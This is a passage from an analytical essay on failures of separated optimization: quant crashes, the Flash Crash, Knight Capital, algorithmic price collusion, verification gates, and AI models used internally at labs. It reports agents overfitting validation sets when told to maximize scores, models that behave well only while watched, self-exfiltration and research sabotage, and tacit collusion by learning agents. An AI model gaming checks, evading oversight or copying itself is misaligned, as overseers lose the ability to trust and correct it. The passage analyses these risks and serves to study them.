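By Thursday evening the more heavily indebted version had lost a quarter of its capital. Cutting risk, the standard response to such losses, made things worse for anyone who did it late. A fund that kept its $8 of positions through Friday would have ended the day down about 7%. One that halved its positions on Wednesday evening would have lost less on Thursday but missed half of Friday's rebound, and ended down about 11%.

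Khandani and Lo suggest that one or more large funds quickly closed out their stock positions, perhaps to cover losses on unrelated mortgage investments. This pushed down the prices of stocks those funds owned and pushed up the prices of stocks they had bet against. Other funds with similar positions lost money, reached their loss limits, and closed out their positions too, which caused more losses.

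The funds held similar positions even though they had developed their strategies separately. Their software searched the same historical data and found the same patterns, such as the tendency of cheap stocks to do well. Many funds also used the same few commercial models to measure and limit risk. When one controller is copied to a thousand schools, failures coincide because the controllers are identical. The funds' strategies failed together without having been copied, and each failure also made the next one more likely.

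A little arithmetic shows how similarity turns into a loop. Suppose that each 1% fall in the value of the shared positions leads to forced sales that cause a further fall of g%. The falls then add up to

total fall = first fall / (1 − g)

Suppose each fund sells $50 million of its positions for every 1% fall, and every $100 million of sales lowers prices by 0.1%. With ten such funds, g is 0.5, meaning each fall causes a further fall half as large, and a first fall of 2% becomes 4%. With sixteen, g is 0.8 and the same fall becomes 10%. With twenty, g reaches 1, and the selling continues until outside buyers step in or the funds have nothing left to sell. A fund that included its own sales in its backtest, but nobody else's, would use a g of 0.05 and expect a fall of 2.1%. The outcome depends on the number of similar funds, which isn't in the price history that the fund's software searched.

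A longer history would not have helped either. In August 1998, a crisis over Russian debt nearly destroyed the fund Long-Term Capital Management and forced sales across the bond markets, but the reconstructed stock strategy showed no sign of trouble that month. Fewer funds traded both bonds and stocks in 1998, less money followed such strategies, and the funds probably borrowed less. A backtest that covered the worst recent crisis would therefore have been reassuring.

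The evidence for forced selling is good but indirect. The sharp rebound on Friday suggests that a rush to sell had moved prices, since new information about the companies would have had a longer effect. In a follow-up paper with the same main title, Khandani and Lo used records of individual trades and found unusually heavy trading in the stocks that common quantitative rules ranked as most or least attractive. They traced the start to two bursts of selling, on the morning of August 1 and on August 6. They also found signs that the traders who normally stand ready to buy and sell began withdrawing money on August 8, which would have made each sale move prices further.

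But Khandani and Lo never saw any fund's positions, could not identify the first seller, and ignored trading costs in their reconstruction. They called their conclusions "speculative, tentative, and based solely on indirect evidence." They wrote in their first paper that some people in the industry already knew the answer, but took this back in the second because participants may have seen only their own part of events.

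August 2007 is the clearest case in this field of harm that began when strategies were developed and grew as they were used. The searches were kept away from the live market, and many of the strategies they produced were sound, since the profits returned once the selling stopped. The episode also gives little reason to connect the search to the market. An optimizer that learned from live results would have taken heavy losses on Tuesday and probably reduced its positions on Wednesday, along with the other funds. The funds didn't know one another's holdings, and a live connection to the market doesn't provide that information.

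### The Flash Crash: a program that ignored prices

In two later episodes, the failure came at the last step, when a program carries out orders.

On the afternoon of May 6, 2010, US share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes. The main indices were already down more than 4% on the day when they fell another 5–6%, according to the summary of the official report that TraderPlanet reproduces. The Dow Jones Industrial Average was at one point down nearly 1,000 points and closed down 348, according to MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010).

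The report, by staff of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), focused on one large investor that was using a program to sell futures contracts on the S&P 500 index. TraderPlanet names the investor as Waddell & Reed Financial. FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in ‘flash crash’ probe* notes that one firm in the investigation only sold between 2:32 and 2:51 p.m.

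The program aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. In a calm market, this is a sensible way to avoid attention. If other traders exchange 10,000 contracts in a minute, the program sells 900 in the next. But in a panic, fast trading programs may pass the same contracts back and forth among themselves. Volume might then rise to 50,000 although few people want to buy, and the program would sell 4,500 because its rule takes higher volume to mean that the market can absorb more. *SEC CFTC issues report on May 6 2010* (2010) quotes the report's warning that high volume is not a reliable sign of a market's ability to absorb sales, especially when prices are volatile.

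How much this one program contributed to the crash is still disputed. According to the same lessons, interactions between execution programs and other trading algorithms were partly to blame. In 2015, US authorities charged Navinder Singh Sarao, a trader in London, with manipulating the same futures market, including on the day of the crash, by placing large orders that he meant to cancel. He pleaded guilty in 2016. Prices had also been falling for hours on other news. If one large order could set off the crash, the market was probably already fragile.

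Confining the software's design would have made no difference, because the selling program was a finished product that correctly followed a fixed rule. Testing it on past data might not have revealed the problem either, since recorded prices and volumes cannot show how other programs would react to its sales. A simulator that included those reactions might have. A brief loss of contact did help. At about 2:45 p.m., the futures exchange automatically stopped trading for five seconds, and after trading resumed, the price of the futures steadied and began to recover. The pause interrupted the loop, although it was too short for people to work out what was happening.

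### Knight Capital: the wrong program on one server

Two years later, a failure entirely within the brokerage Knight Capital nearly destroyed the firm in 45 minutes. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes Knight's order router, a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones for the exchanges and ran on eight servers. In late July 2012, Knight installed new code for a trading scheme due to start on August 1, but a technician forgot to copy it to one of the servers.

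That server still held code called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. When Power Peg was in use, a counter stopped it once it had filled a customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and never retested Power Peg. The new code reused the flag that had once switched Power Peg on. When orders carrying that flag reached the eighth server on August 1, they activated Power Peg, which no longer stopped after filling an order.

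From 212 customer orders, the router produced 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or about 19,000 trades per order. Knight ended up owning $3.5 billion of stocks it did not want and owing $3.15 billion of others. It lost more than $460 million closing these positions. In 37 stocks, Knight accounted for over half of all trading while the price moved by more than 10%, so some other investors paid too much and some got a bargain.

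From about 8:01 a.m., before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled." Nobody acted on them, since Knight had not designed such messages as alerts and staff did not usually read them. The unwanted trades then accumulated in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could stop the router. The positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second that morning, so an automatic limit would have been triggered almost at once. Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the SEC's charges, in the first case under a 2010 rule on controlling access to markets.

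The Knight case shows that review before release protects people only if the product they reviewed is the one that runs. Knight wrote its new code away from the market, as proponents of separation recommend, and the seven servers that received it worked correctly. The eighth server traded using a different program. Knight's router wasn't searching for anything, so the case isn't evidence of how an optimizer behaves.

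Requiring a person to approve each outgoing order would have prevented the disaster, but the business depended on speed and could not have operated that way. A weaker form of separation would have been practical, letting the router act without approval until its orders no longer matched the incoming ones. A similar check would not have flagged the orders in the Flash Crash, because the investor did want to sell that many contracts. The investor needed a program that took prices into account.

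### Pricing programs that learn to punish a price cut

A strategy can also succeed for its owner at other people's expense. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) let pricing programs compete in a simulated market. The programs consistently learned to charge more than the competitive price, even though they could not communicate with one another. They used Q-learning, a trial-and-error method that also learned to cooperate in the tests by Krueger and colleagues.

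A Q-learning program keeps an estimate of how much profit each price will bring in each situation, for example after a rival's price cut. After every round it updates the estimate for the price it just charged:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit this round + δ × best estimate for the next situation)

Here α sets how much one result changes the estimate, and δ sets how much later profits count. At first the program tries many prices, and over time it increasingly picks the one with the highest estimate. Nothing in the formula refers to rivals or cooperation.

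High prices alone are weak evidence of collusion, because a program that had learned badly might also charge too much. The response to a price cut is better evidence. In Calvano and colleagues' simulations, the programs punished a cut by temporarily lowering their own prices, then gradually returned to the high price.

Suppose two shops each earn $10,000 a week when both charge a high price and $4,000 when both charge a low one. A shop that undercuts the other earns $15,000 for one week. If the rival never reacts, undercutting is profitable. If the rival responds with a week of low prices, and next week's profits count for 95% of this week's, the shop gains $5,000 now and loses 0.95 × $6,000, or $5,700, so undercutting is slightly unprofitable. Three weeks of low prices would raise the loss to about $16,300. A pricing program that has learned this keeps its price high, so customers keep paying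 that price, and the shop's owner may never know why it does not fall.

It is uncertain how far this applies to real shops, partly because Q-learning is slow. Suppose two programs can each choose among ten prices and remember both shops' last prices. Each program then has 100 situations with ten possible prices in each, or 1,000 estimates to learn. If it has to try each price 100 times in each situation, it needs 100,000 rounds. That would take 274 years for a shop that changes its price once a day, and about ten weeks for one that changes it every minute. Early results also go out of date because the other program is learning at the same time.

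The other doubt is how realistic the simulations are. Calvano and colleagues found that the result held when they changed costs, demand, the number of competitors and the amount of uncertainty, but these were all variations on one economic model. Real rivals may use different software or set prices by hand. They also enter and leave the market, and customers respond in ways the model leaves out.

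Slow learning can be solved by training the program in a simulator before using it, which is a form of confinement. Learning on live customers would mean months of random prices, which few shops could afford. A simulator can run 100,000 rounds cheaply, so confinement might produce a harmful program that would have been too expensive to develop through direct contact. This would raise ΔP in the earlier inequality. The simulator would also let an inspector cut a rival's price and see whether the program retaliates, which is harder to arrange in a real market. It is less clear what would happen when two separately trained programs first meet, since each would have learned to deal with a different partner. Shops that buy the same software from one supplier are more likely to end up with compatible programs.

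Evidence from real prices is harder to interpret. In Germany, pricing software for filling stations became widely available in 2017. The economist Stephanie Assad and colleagues studied local markets with two stations and found that profit margins did not change when only one station adopted the software but rose when both did, as one would expect if the programs had learned not to undercut each other. The researchers had no list of which stations used the software, so they inferred it from sudden changes in stations' pricing. They also could not see inside the programs, so they could not tell from prices alone whether the software had learned to punish price cuts or worked in some other way.

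### AI traders that hold back

Traders can also gain by competing less. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, simulated a market in which reinforcement-learning programs took the place of traders with private information about an asset's value. Such traders have to be careful, because heavy buying raises the price and gives the information away. The programs kept their profits above the competitive level without any agreement, communication or intent.

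A simplified example shows how two traders can gain by both holding back. Both know that a share is worth $12 more than its current price, and every 1,000 shares they buy between them raise the price by $1. If each buys the amount that is most profitable given what the other buys, each buys 4,000 shares, the price rises by $8, and each makes $4 a share, or $16,000. If each buys only 3,000, the price rises by $6 and each makes $6 a share, or $18,000. But either could then make $20,250 by buying 4,500 while the other still buys 3,000, so holding back is stable only if something discourages them from buying more.

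Other investors lose when the traders hold back. Those who sell get a worse price, and those who use prices to decide where to invest have less information, because the price has moved half of the way to the true value instead of two-thirds.

Fair Observer summarizes two ways the programs in the study came to hold back from trading heavily. One is a price trigger, which punishes deviations much as the pricing programs did. The other is a bias that the programs share because they learn in the same way. For example, a program may trade heavily a few times, lose money through bad luck, and come to rate heavy trading as unprofitable. If it then stops trading heavily, it never gets the results that would correct that rating. When every program makes this error, they all hold back and all profit, without any of them punishing another.

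Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to calling any of this collusion, because the word means a secret agreement and suggests wrongdoing, and Dou and colleagues rule out both an agreement and intent. The objection is fair as a point about language, and perhaps about law, especially for the shared bias. The label matters less to the investor on the other side of the trade, who gets the same bad price either way. But it does affect the remedy, because a ban on agreements would not cover either mechanism. Using programs that learn in different ways might weaken the shared bias but do little about punishment.

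The shared bias is the more troubling finding for confinement, because two firms could train their trading programs in separate buildings, with no connection to each other or to the market, and still release programs that both hold back, simply because both firms used a standard learning method. Searching the same data can lead funds to the same positions, as it did in August 2007, and in these simulations learning in the same way led programs to the same behavior.

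In April 2025, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that firms relying on a small number of AI models could take similar positions and react alike under stress. It also raised the possibility that a trading model might learn that market stress is profitable and act to make it more likely. This is the bank-run forecaster's incentive, except that the reward is money. These warnings are about what could happen, whereas the losses of August 2007, the Flash Crash and Knight's 4 million trades were real events involving much simpler software. The trading programs that learned to hold back did so in a simulated market, where Dou and colleagues knew the true value of every asset and could measure how far each price fell short of it. In a real market nobody knows that value at the time, so the same behavior would be much harder to detect.

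## Checks between the pipeline and the world

A fund that keeps its search software away from the market can check a trading strategy before risking money on it. The value of separation therefore depends largely on how well someone does that check, and some kinds of checks can establish much more than others.

### How many faults get through

Let f be the share of products that are faulty before the check, c the chance that the gate catches a faulty product, and r the chance that it rejects a sound one. Then

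share of passed products that are faulty = f(1 − c) / [f(1 − c) + (1 − f)(1 − r)]

Suppose the heating firm's software designs 1,000 controllers and 100 of them are dangerous. The gate catches 90% of the dangerous ones and rejects 5% of the others, so it passes 10 dangerous controllers and 855 sound ones. The dangerous share falls from 10% to 1.2%. If the gate rejected half of the sound controllers, the share would be 2.2%, and the engineers would have a strong reason to bypass it. OpenAI found that some coding tests were too strict in this way because programmers had written them to validate one particular change.

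The calculation assumes that each design gets one attempt. Suppose instead that only one candidate in 100 is sound and the software keeps submitting candidates until one passes. With the same gate, it needs about nine attempts on average, and 91% of the candidates that pass are faulty. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) point out in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* that more attempts cannot lower this percentage. They had language models write short programs, used a standard set of tests as the gate, and ran a larger hidden set to check which passing programs worked. Among programs that passed the standard tests, those from weaker models failed the hidden tests more often. Many of the weaker models could not match a single attempt by a strong model, however many times they retried. When the researchers subtracted points for each faulty program that passed the standard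 tests, the best number of attempts was often below ten and sometimes zero.

Ordinary software tests can miss many problems. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI systems, found that project maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI-written code changes that passed the tests in a popular benchmark. According to The Decoder, four experienced developers reviewed 296 changes, and many of the rejections were for functional errors rather than style. The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and could not respond to comments, so the figure is better evidence about the tests than about what agents can do.

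A search that learns from the gate also lowers c. Suppose the gate can detect the faults in 90 of the 100 dangerous controllers but not in the other ten. If the software creates new designs by varying the ones that passed, the detectable faults die out and the undetectable ones spread. If 10% of all designs are still dangerous but the gate can no longer detect any of their faults, 10.5% of the controllers that pass are dangerous. That is slightly worse than the 10% without a gate, because the gate now rejects only sound designs. Ofria's digital organisms evolved past his test in much the same way.

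### What a proof checker settles

A stronger search does not weaken the check when the product is a formal proof. In the programming language Lean, a proof is a chain of small steps, and a checking program accepts it only if every step follows from fixed logical rules. Unless it has a bug, the checker rejects an invalid proof even if that proof is the best of a billion attempts.

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes a search on that scale. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and for about 90 years mathematicians had wanted to know whether smooth motion can break down. About 10,000 AI agents worked on the problem together. They were monitored and isolated, but could run code and read a stored copy of the internet. They found a proof after 88 hours, having produced about 130 billion tokens (pieces of text). Another model, GPT-6 Astra, then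 spent 17 hours writing the proof in Lean and checking it. As The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* notes, anyone can rerun the check, so nobody has to trust OpenAI about the mathematics. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) reports that a competing project by Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge also relied heavily on Lean.

Lean can verify that the formal statement follows, but not that it is the statement people had in mind. The official problem accepts a proof of any one of four statements. A and B are versions of the claim that smooth motion always continues, and C and D are versions of the claim that it can break down. OpenAI proved C and D. In its proof, a fluid starts at rest and a smooth outside force acts on it. The fluid's energy stays finite, but its speed grows without limit in a finite time. Someone who hears only that "fluids can blow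 up" may assume that no outside force is necessary, which this theorem does not establish.

People also have to check that the Lean definitions of a smooth force, finite energy and the equations themselves match the official ones. This is manageable because the definitions are much shorter than the proof, but a small slip can make a theorem worthless. Suppose the heating firm wants a proof that its controller keeps the hot-water tank at 60 °C whenever the outdoor temperature is between −10 and 20 °C, but an engineer types the range backward, as "at least 20 and at most −10". No temperature satisfies both conditions, so the theorem is true of every controller, even one that never turns on the boiler, and Lean will accept the proof.

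Even the right theorem is about a mathematical model. OpenAI explains that a real fluid cannot move infinitely fast, so a blowup means the equations have stopped describing the fluid. Similarly, a proof about a simulated school applies to a real school only as far as the simulator is accurate.

### What a clinical trial settles

Nobody can yet prove how a new molecule will affect a patient's lungs, so drug developers have to test it on people. Rentosertib is a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs that patients typically survive for two to four years after diagnosis. Insilico Medicine (2026) used one AI system to choose the protein that the drug acts on and another to design the molecule, but neither system treats patients. The company typically takes 12 to 18 months to select a drug candidate, and chemists make and test only 60 to 200 molecules in that time.

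The drug has reached patients in stages. An early trial tested its safety and how the body handles it. Phase 2a then randomly assigned 71 patients to a placebo or one of three dosing schedules for 12 weeks. Side effects were about equally common in all groups. Patients on 60 mg once a day could blow out an average of 98.4 mL more air than at the start, while those on the placebo lost 20.3 mL. Each group had only about 18 patients, so the results justified a larger trial but not approval. The first Phase 3 patient received a dose in September 2026, and the trial is due to enroll 320 patients and treat them for 52 weeks.

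Random assignment makes this a strong gate. The groups differ only by chance and by treatment, so a difference too large for chance must come from the drug, even if nobody understands how the drug works. But the trial can miss rare harms. If half of the 320 patients take the drug, a side effect that affects one patient in 100 has an 80% chance of appearing at least once, while one that affects one in 1,000 has a 15% chance. A harm that takes two years to develop will not appear. The trial also measures air volume as a proxy for what patients want, which is to live longer and breathe more easily.

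A trial exposes people to the product but gives the optimizer very little feedback. Running 1,000 such trials one after another would take a thousand years and 320,000 patients. These requirements protect the trial from the repeated tuning that makes a cheaper test less reliable.

### Why a held-out test wears out

A held-out test may take only seconds, which makes it easy to overuse. Each use gives the search some information about the test cases, and later candidates start to fit them. Even a new test supports conclusions only about cases like the ones it samples. In Gallego's test, 16 of 53 fast programs had gains that did not transfer, but the test covered only one extra configuration per task.

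Dwork, Feldman and colleagues showed how quickly this can happen in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015). They generated 10,000 training records and 10,000 held-out records, each with 10,000 random measurements and a label chosen by coin flip. No classifier can have a true accuracy above 50% on such data. A simulated analyst kept the measurements that seemed related to the label in both sets, combined 500 of them into a classifier, and tested it on the same held-out records. The measured accuracy was above 63%.

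About 500 of the 10,000 measurements pass both filters by luck alone. Each leans toward the right label by about 0.015 standard deviations on the held-out records. Their sum leans by about 7.6, with a random spread of √500, or 22.4. That is a third of a standard deviation, which is enough to get 63% of the held-out records right, but the lean disappears on new records.

Dwork and colleagues' remedy, Thresholdout, controls the analyst's access to the held-out data. If the training and held-out results are close, it only confirms the training result. If they differ by more than a set amount, it returns a corrected figure with random noise added and subtracts one from a budget. When the budget runs out, it stops answering. In the same experiment, Thresholdout prevented the false result and still let the analyst find real patterns when they existed. A check that returns little more than "yes"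 gives a search little information to exploit, much as a low-bandwidth oracle has little room to send a dangerous message.

Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, apply the idea to AI agents that repeatedly modify a system and keep the changes that score better. Their method tells the agent only which change it accepted, if any. It then accounts for every sequence of answers the agent could have received. In round t, after p earlier acceptances and with K candidates per round, it allows each comparison an error probability of

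δ = α / [t(t + 1)(p + 1)(p + 2) × C(t − 1, p) × K^(p + 1)]

Here α is the acceptable chance of even one false acceptance in the whole run, and C(t − 1, p) is the number of ways to place p acceptances among the earlier rounds. With α = 5% and K = 8, δ is 0.0016 in the first round. By round 100, after three acceptances, it is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁶. The smallest improvement that the gate can reliably detect is about

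√(2d ln(2/δ) / n)

where n is the number of test cases and d is the share on which the old and new versions give different results. With 2,000 cases and d = 10%, this threshold rises from 2.7 percentage points in the first round to 6.0 in round 100. The test remains usable only because the gate demands more and more evidence.

Sun and colleagues tested several methods on predicting the type of forest on a piece of land, with 30 runs of 200 rounds each. With 2,000 test cases, the simple rule of accepting the best-scoring change led to 75 false improvements across the runs, nearly a fifth of all acceptances, while their method led to none. The false acceptances did little harm to final accuracy, which rose by almost the same amount either way (7.04 and 7.02 points). The bigger practical difference may be that the simple rule accepted 13 changes per run and theirs accepted about three, since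 each extra change is another chance to introduce a fault that the score does not measure.

Tests seem to lose reliability more slowly in ordinary research than the coin-flip experiment would suggest. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, gave AI research agents only scores from a validation set and found no overfitting on any of eight tasks. Replacing the scores with a single bit, "improved" or "not improved", did not hurt the results. When the agents could see the validation examples and had instructions to maximize the score at all costs, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on data they had never seen at 38 of 102 checkpoints.

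Bertran and colleagues also found a good check for this kind of cheating. They gave a fresh agent a description of the winning method, at most 128 tokens long, and asked it to reproduce the result without the validation data. The agent failed on all 38 overfitted checkpoints and on six of the other 64. In the gate formula, c was 100% and r was 9% on that sample. The check works because the description is too short to contain the answers to thousands of test cases.

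Tests that report several qualities at once may be easier to exploit. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) describes an attacker who submitted thousands of random combinations of two language models to copies of real benchmarks. Some leaderboards revealed only new record averages, while others revealed the full results of any entry that no earlier entry had beaten on every measure. The attacker's final entry falsely ranked first in about 49% of trials when only record averages were revealed and 95% when full results were. The attack was deliberate and used up to 32,768 submissions, and Allouah and Duchi leave open how often the problem arises in normal development. Still, a company that tests for safety, cost and skill together would be wise not to return every number to the search.

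### Reviewers with twice as much to read

Human reviewers can notice things that no test measures, but they have limited time. Suppose the heating firm doubles its output to 2,000 controllers. Its reviewers now have half as long for each design, and they catch 50% of the dangerous ones instead of 90%. The number of dangerous controllers that pass review rises from 10 to 100.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines records from 802 developers at a mid-sized software company. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double each engineer's output of code changes. Monthly changes per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The total volume of changes grew by a factor of 3.1 while the pool of reviewers grew by a factor of only 1.5, so each reviewer had about twice as much to read.

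The share of changes that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. Automated review rose from about 19% to 84% of changes. There were about 310 changes at the end for every 100 at the start, so the number that no human reviewed rose from roughly 11 to 99.

The share of changes that developers later reverted did not rise. He et al. read this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, which seems fair. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. When people did review AI-written changes, they left about 9% more comments than on other changes of similar size, so careful review had not disappeared.

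But a revert happens only if somebody notices a fault, traces it to a particular change, and decides that undoing the change is easier than fixing it. A change that lowered the school's hot-water tank to 40 °C might draw no complaints for months. Once someone fell ill, the firm would probably raise the temperature with a new change, which would not count as a revert. Security holes can go unnoticed until somebody exploits them. He and colleagues acknowledge that their measures miss undetected defects, serious incidents, and code that has become harder to maintain.

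The decline in code review extends beyond one company. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organizations that work on AI and found about half as many review comments per thousand lines as in early 2024. The rate fell for both human-written and AI-written changes.

Academic conferences face similar pressure. In *A track system for handling submissions to competitive TCS conferences*, Feige (2026) writes that papers produced almost entirely by AI and comparable in quality to those at major theoretical computer science conferences are becoming more common. Feige argues that conferences should change their policies in response, and that AI can also make reviewing faster and better. For 2027, ICLR, a machine-learning conference, limited authors to 20 papers each, or one if they had never published at a major conference in the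 field.

Limiting the number of papers leaves reviewers more time for each one. In mathematical fields, a Lean proof could also spare reviewers from checking the mathematics, but they would still have to judge whether the theorem was worth proving.

### Learning from a little contact

The best argument against isolating products completely is that some faults appear only in use. A controller's safety depends on real pipes, caretakers and children, and the firm cannot simulate a hazard it has never thought of.

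Staged release provides some of this information while limiting the harm. If a faulty controller has a 1% chance of causing a visible failure in any one school each winter, installing it in all 3,000 schools at once would cause about 30 failures. If the firm starts with 100 schools, it should expect one failure, and it has a 63% chance of seeing at least one and being able to stop. Including the cases where it sees none and goes ahead with all 3,000 schools the next winter, the expected total over both winters is about 12. A one-winter trial in a single school would have only a 1% chance of revealing the fault.

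A staged release works only if the firm can reverse the first stage. It can remove a controller from 100 schools in a few days, although it cannot undo an illness the controller caused. A model that publishes instructions for making a poison may do its worst damage in the first stage, because the instructions will still be available after the model is withdrawn. Developers should release such products only if they have strong evidence of safety before any contact with the world.

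The people in the first stage must also be able to notice the harm. Trial users liked the flattering version of GPT-4o, which encouraged OpenAI to release it. A product that behaves well only while it is watched could also pass every small stage. If the firm automatically feeds trial results back into the search, the trial becomes part of the score being optimized. Cursor's five-hour updates come close to this.

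Even so, the need for contact with the world is a reason to test the optimizer's products in supervised trials, such as running the brake controller on an unmanned sled, rather than to connect the optimizer itself.

### When a gate makes separation worthwhile

Separation is most valuable when people can specify exactly what the product must do, the check is independent of the search, the search gets feedback from the check only a few times, and testing would reveal any harm. Under these conditions, the check can make ΔP negative, because the products people use are safer than they would have been without it.

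Strength in one condition can partly make up for weakness in another. Lean needs no limit on attempts, because its rules leave a search nothing to exploit once the theorem is stated correctly. A drug trial is less exactly specified, but it is independent of the design software and too slow to tune against. A held-out test drawn from the same simulator as the training data is not very independent even on its first use. Review by a model from the same family as the designer has a similar weakness, since both may miss the same faults.

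The firm's 40 °C water tank might pass even a two-week trial in one school, because bacteria need time to multiply and most people exposed to them don't fall ill. A rule keeping the tank at or above 60 °C would prevent the fault however hard the software searched, but only if an engineer had thought to add it.

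## AI models used only inside the companies that build them

Internal deployment is a company's use of its own AI model, whether or not outsiders ever get access to it. A check before release does not prevent harm from a model that the company already uses every day. Suppose the heating firm writes new design software and decides it is too risky to sell. Its engineers still use it to write controllers, run simulations and draft the next version. Customers can't misuse the software, but 3,000 schools may run controllers it wrote.

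Keeping a model internal limits who can use it, whereas the oracle and tool proposals limit what a system can do. An unreleased coding agent may have a few thousand users and permission to change the company's software, while a public chatbot without tools may have millions of users and hardly any power to act. The coding agent is in direct contact with the company's computers, which are part of the world, so keeping it internal removes only some of A, the harm it could do by its own actions.

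Companies give their models this access because it is useful. *AI companies' unmonitored internal AI use poses serious risks* describes unreleased models writing security-critical code and analyzing the results of safety tests. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says the company delegates a growing share of AI development to AI. If this went far enough, it would lead to recursive self-improvement, in which a system designs and develops its own successor without people. Anthropic wrote that it had not reached that point. A model can also write or score its successor's training data, so its habits can pass to the successor, as a habit of mentioning goblins did at OpenAI.

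### How much of the work Claude leads

In September 2026 Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. The estimate appears in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which also covers the oversight of AI agents and the use of computing power.

IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) describes how Anthropic measured AI involvement in its internal AI research and development. Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories, 378 of them at the finest level of detail. Claude then investigated how people and AI carried out each kind of task. A separate Claude model rated the result on a scale, developed by the research group Epoch AI, that runs from no AI involvement to full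 autonomy. AI "leads" when it does most of a task from a high-level instruction and people only supervise. Claude did not reach full autonomy on any of the work measured. More than 90% of the work was at the level of collaboration or above, and collaboration made up the largest part.

The obvious weakness is that Claude rated its own work. Suppose Claude actually led 20% of the work, but the rater missed a tenth of that and wrongly credited Claude with leading a tenth of the rest. The reported share would be 18% + 8% = 26%. With the same error rates, February's figure would have been about 10% even if Claude had led nothing, but it was under 1%. Rating errors are therefore less likely to explain the rise than to have distorted the later figure, provided that Anthropic rated both months in the same way.

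The share can also grow without AI replacing any human work. A reader commenting on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, objects that such measures ignore how AI changes the work a company does. If people at a company lead 100 tasks and Claude takes on 35 extra ones that nobody would otherwise have done, Claude leads 35 of 135 tasks, or 26%, while people still lead the same 100.

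The share of work that AI leads also doesn't measure how important that work is. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) describes the worry as a shift toward AI making the more consequential decisions, such as which direction research should take. A model that led only 5% of the work could have great influence if that 5% included the safety tests. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* provides a little evidence on Claude's research judgment. In an internal experiment, Claude chose the next step at difficult points in real research sessions. It matched the human researcher's judgment 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026.

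There is an outside estimate of the speed of the work, but not of the 26%. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluation organization METR examined internal data, scores for unreleased models and interviews with staff. According to Globaia's summary, METR thinks Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times would not surprise it. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the speedup, so AI alone would put the rate at roughly 1.8 times the old one. That is close to what Anthropic believed in August. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that the company describes its research as significantly faster because of AI, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without it.

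METR also found that the speedup came mainly from AI helping researchers, and that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training. People therefore still help build each new model, which gives them a chance to notice a defect in the current model before it carries over to the next.

### The argument over keeping the strongest models inside

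Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, published November 24, that many employees no longer believed their companies' strongest models could be safely released. More than two dozen sources described models that were far more powerful than the public ones and difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Some people inside and outside the companies favored reserving future frontier models for internal use, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely. Some insiders thought the control problem was fixable. The sources were anonymous, so readers cannot tell how many people hold each view.

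The strongest argument for withholding a model from the public is that it reduces misuse. Suppose one person in a million would use a powerful model for a serious attack. A model with 500 million users would have about 500 such people among them, while a company with 5,000 employees would have about a 0.5% chance of employing even one. Employees are also known to the company, under contract and supervised, which makes misuse easier to trace.

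Withholding a model from release also keeps its weights on fewer computers, so there are fewer places to steal them from. It gives the company time to test the model, and to switch it off if staff find a fault, before any outsider has used it. The company may still run many copies internally, however. OpenAI used about 10,000 agents on the Navier–Stokes problem alone.

The public need not lose all the benefits. Mills describes a proposal to keep the strongest models inside the companies but offer outside access through products for business, science, mathematics and other fields. An Anthropic mathematician has already used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and anyone can study the proof without access to the model. This arrangement makes the internal model close to an upstream optimizer, and it is only as safe as the gate for each product. Mathematics has proof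 checkers, but a company that sold ordinary software written by its secret model would have much weaker checks.

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) compares testing AI only before release to testing cars and toys, where most of the danger is to customers. But even before release, thieves can steal a powerful model, employees can misuse it, and if it has goals its developers did not intend, it can sabotage research or try to copy itself elsewhere. A test just before release comes too late to prevent these harms. METR recommended testing for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use, and forecasting them before training.

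METR also observes that training a model is in one respect harder to reverse than letting customers query it on the company's computers. A company can end the risks of customer or internal use by stopping that use, but once the weights exist, someone can steal them even if nobody is using the model. Deleting the weights would remove that risk, though a company that has spent heavily on training has a strong reason to keep them.

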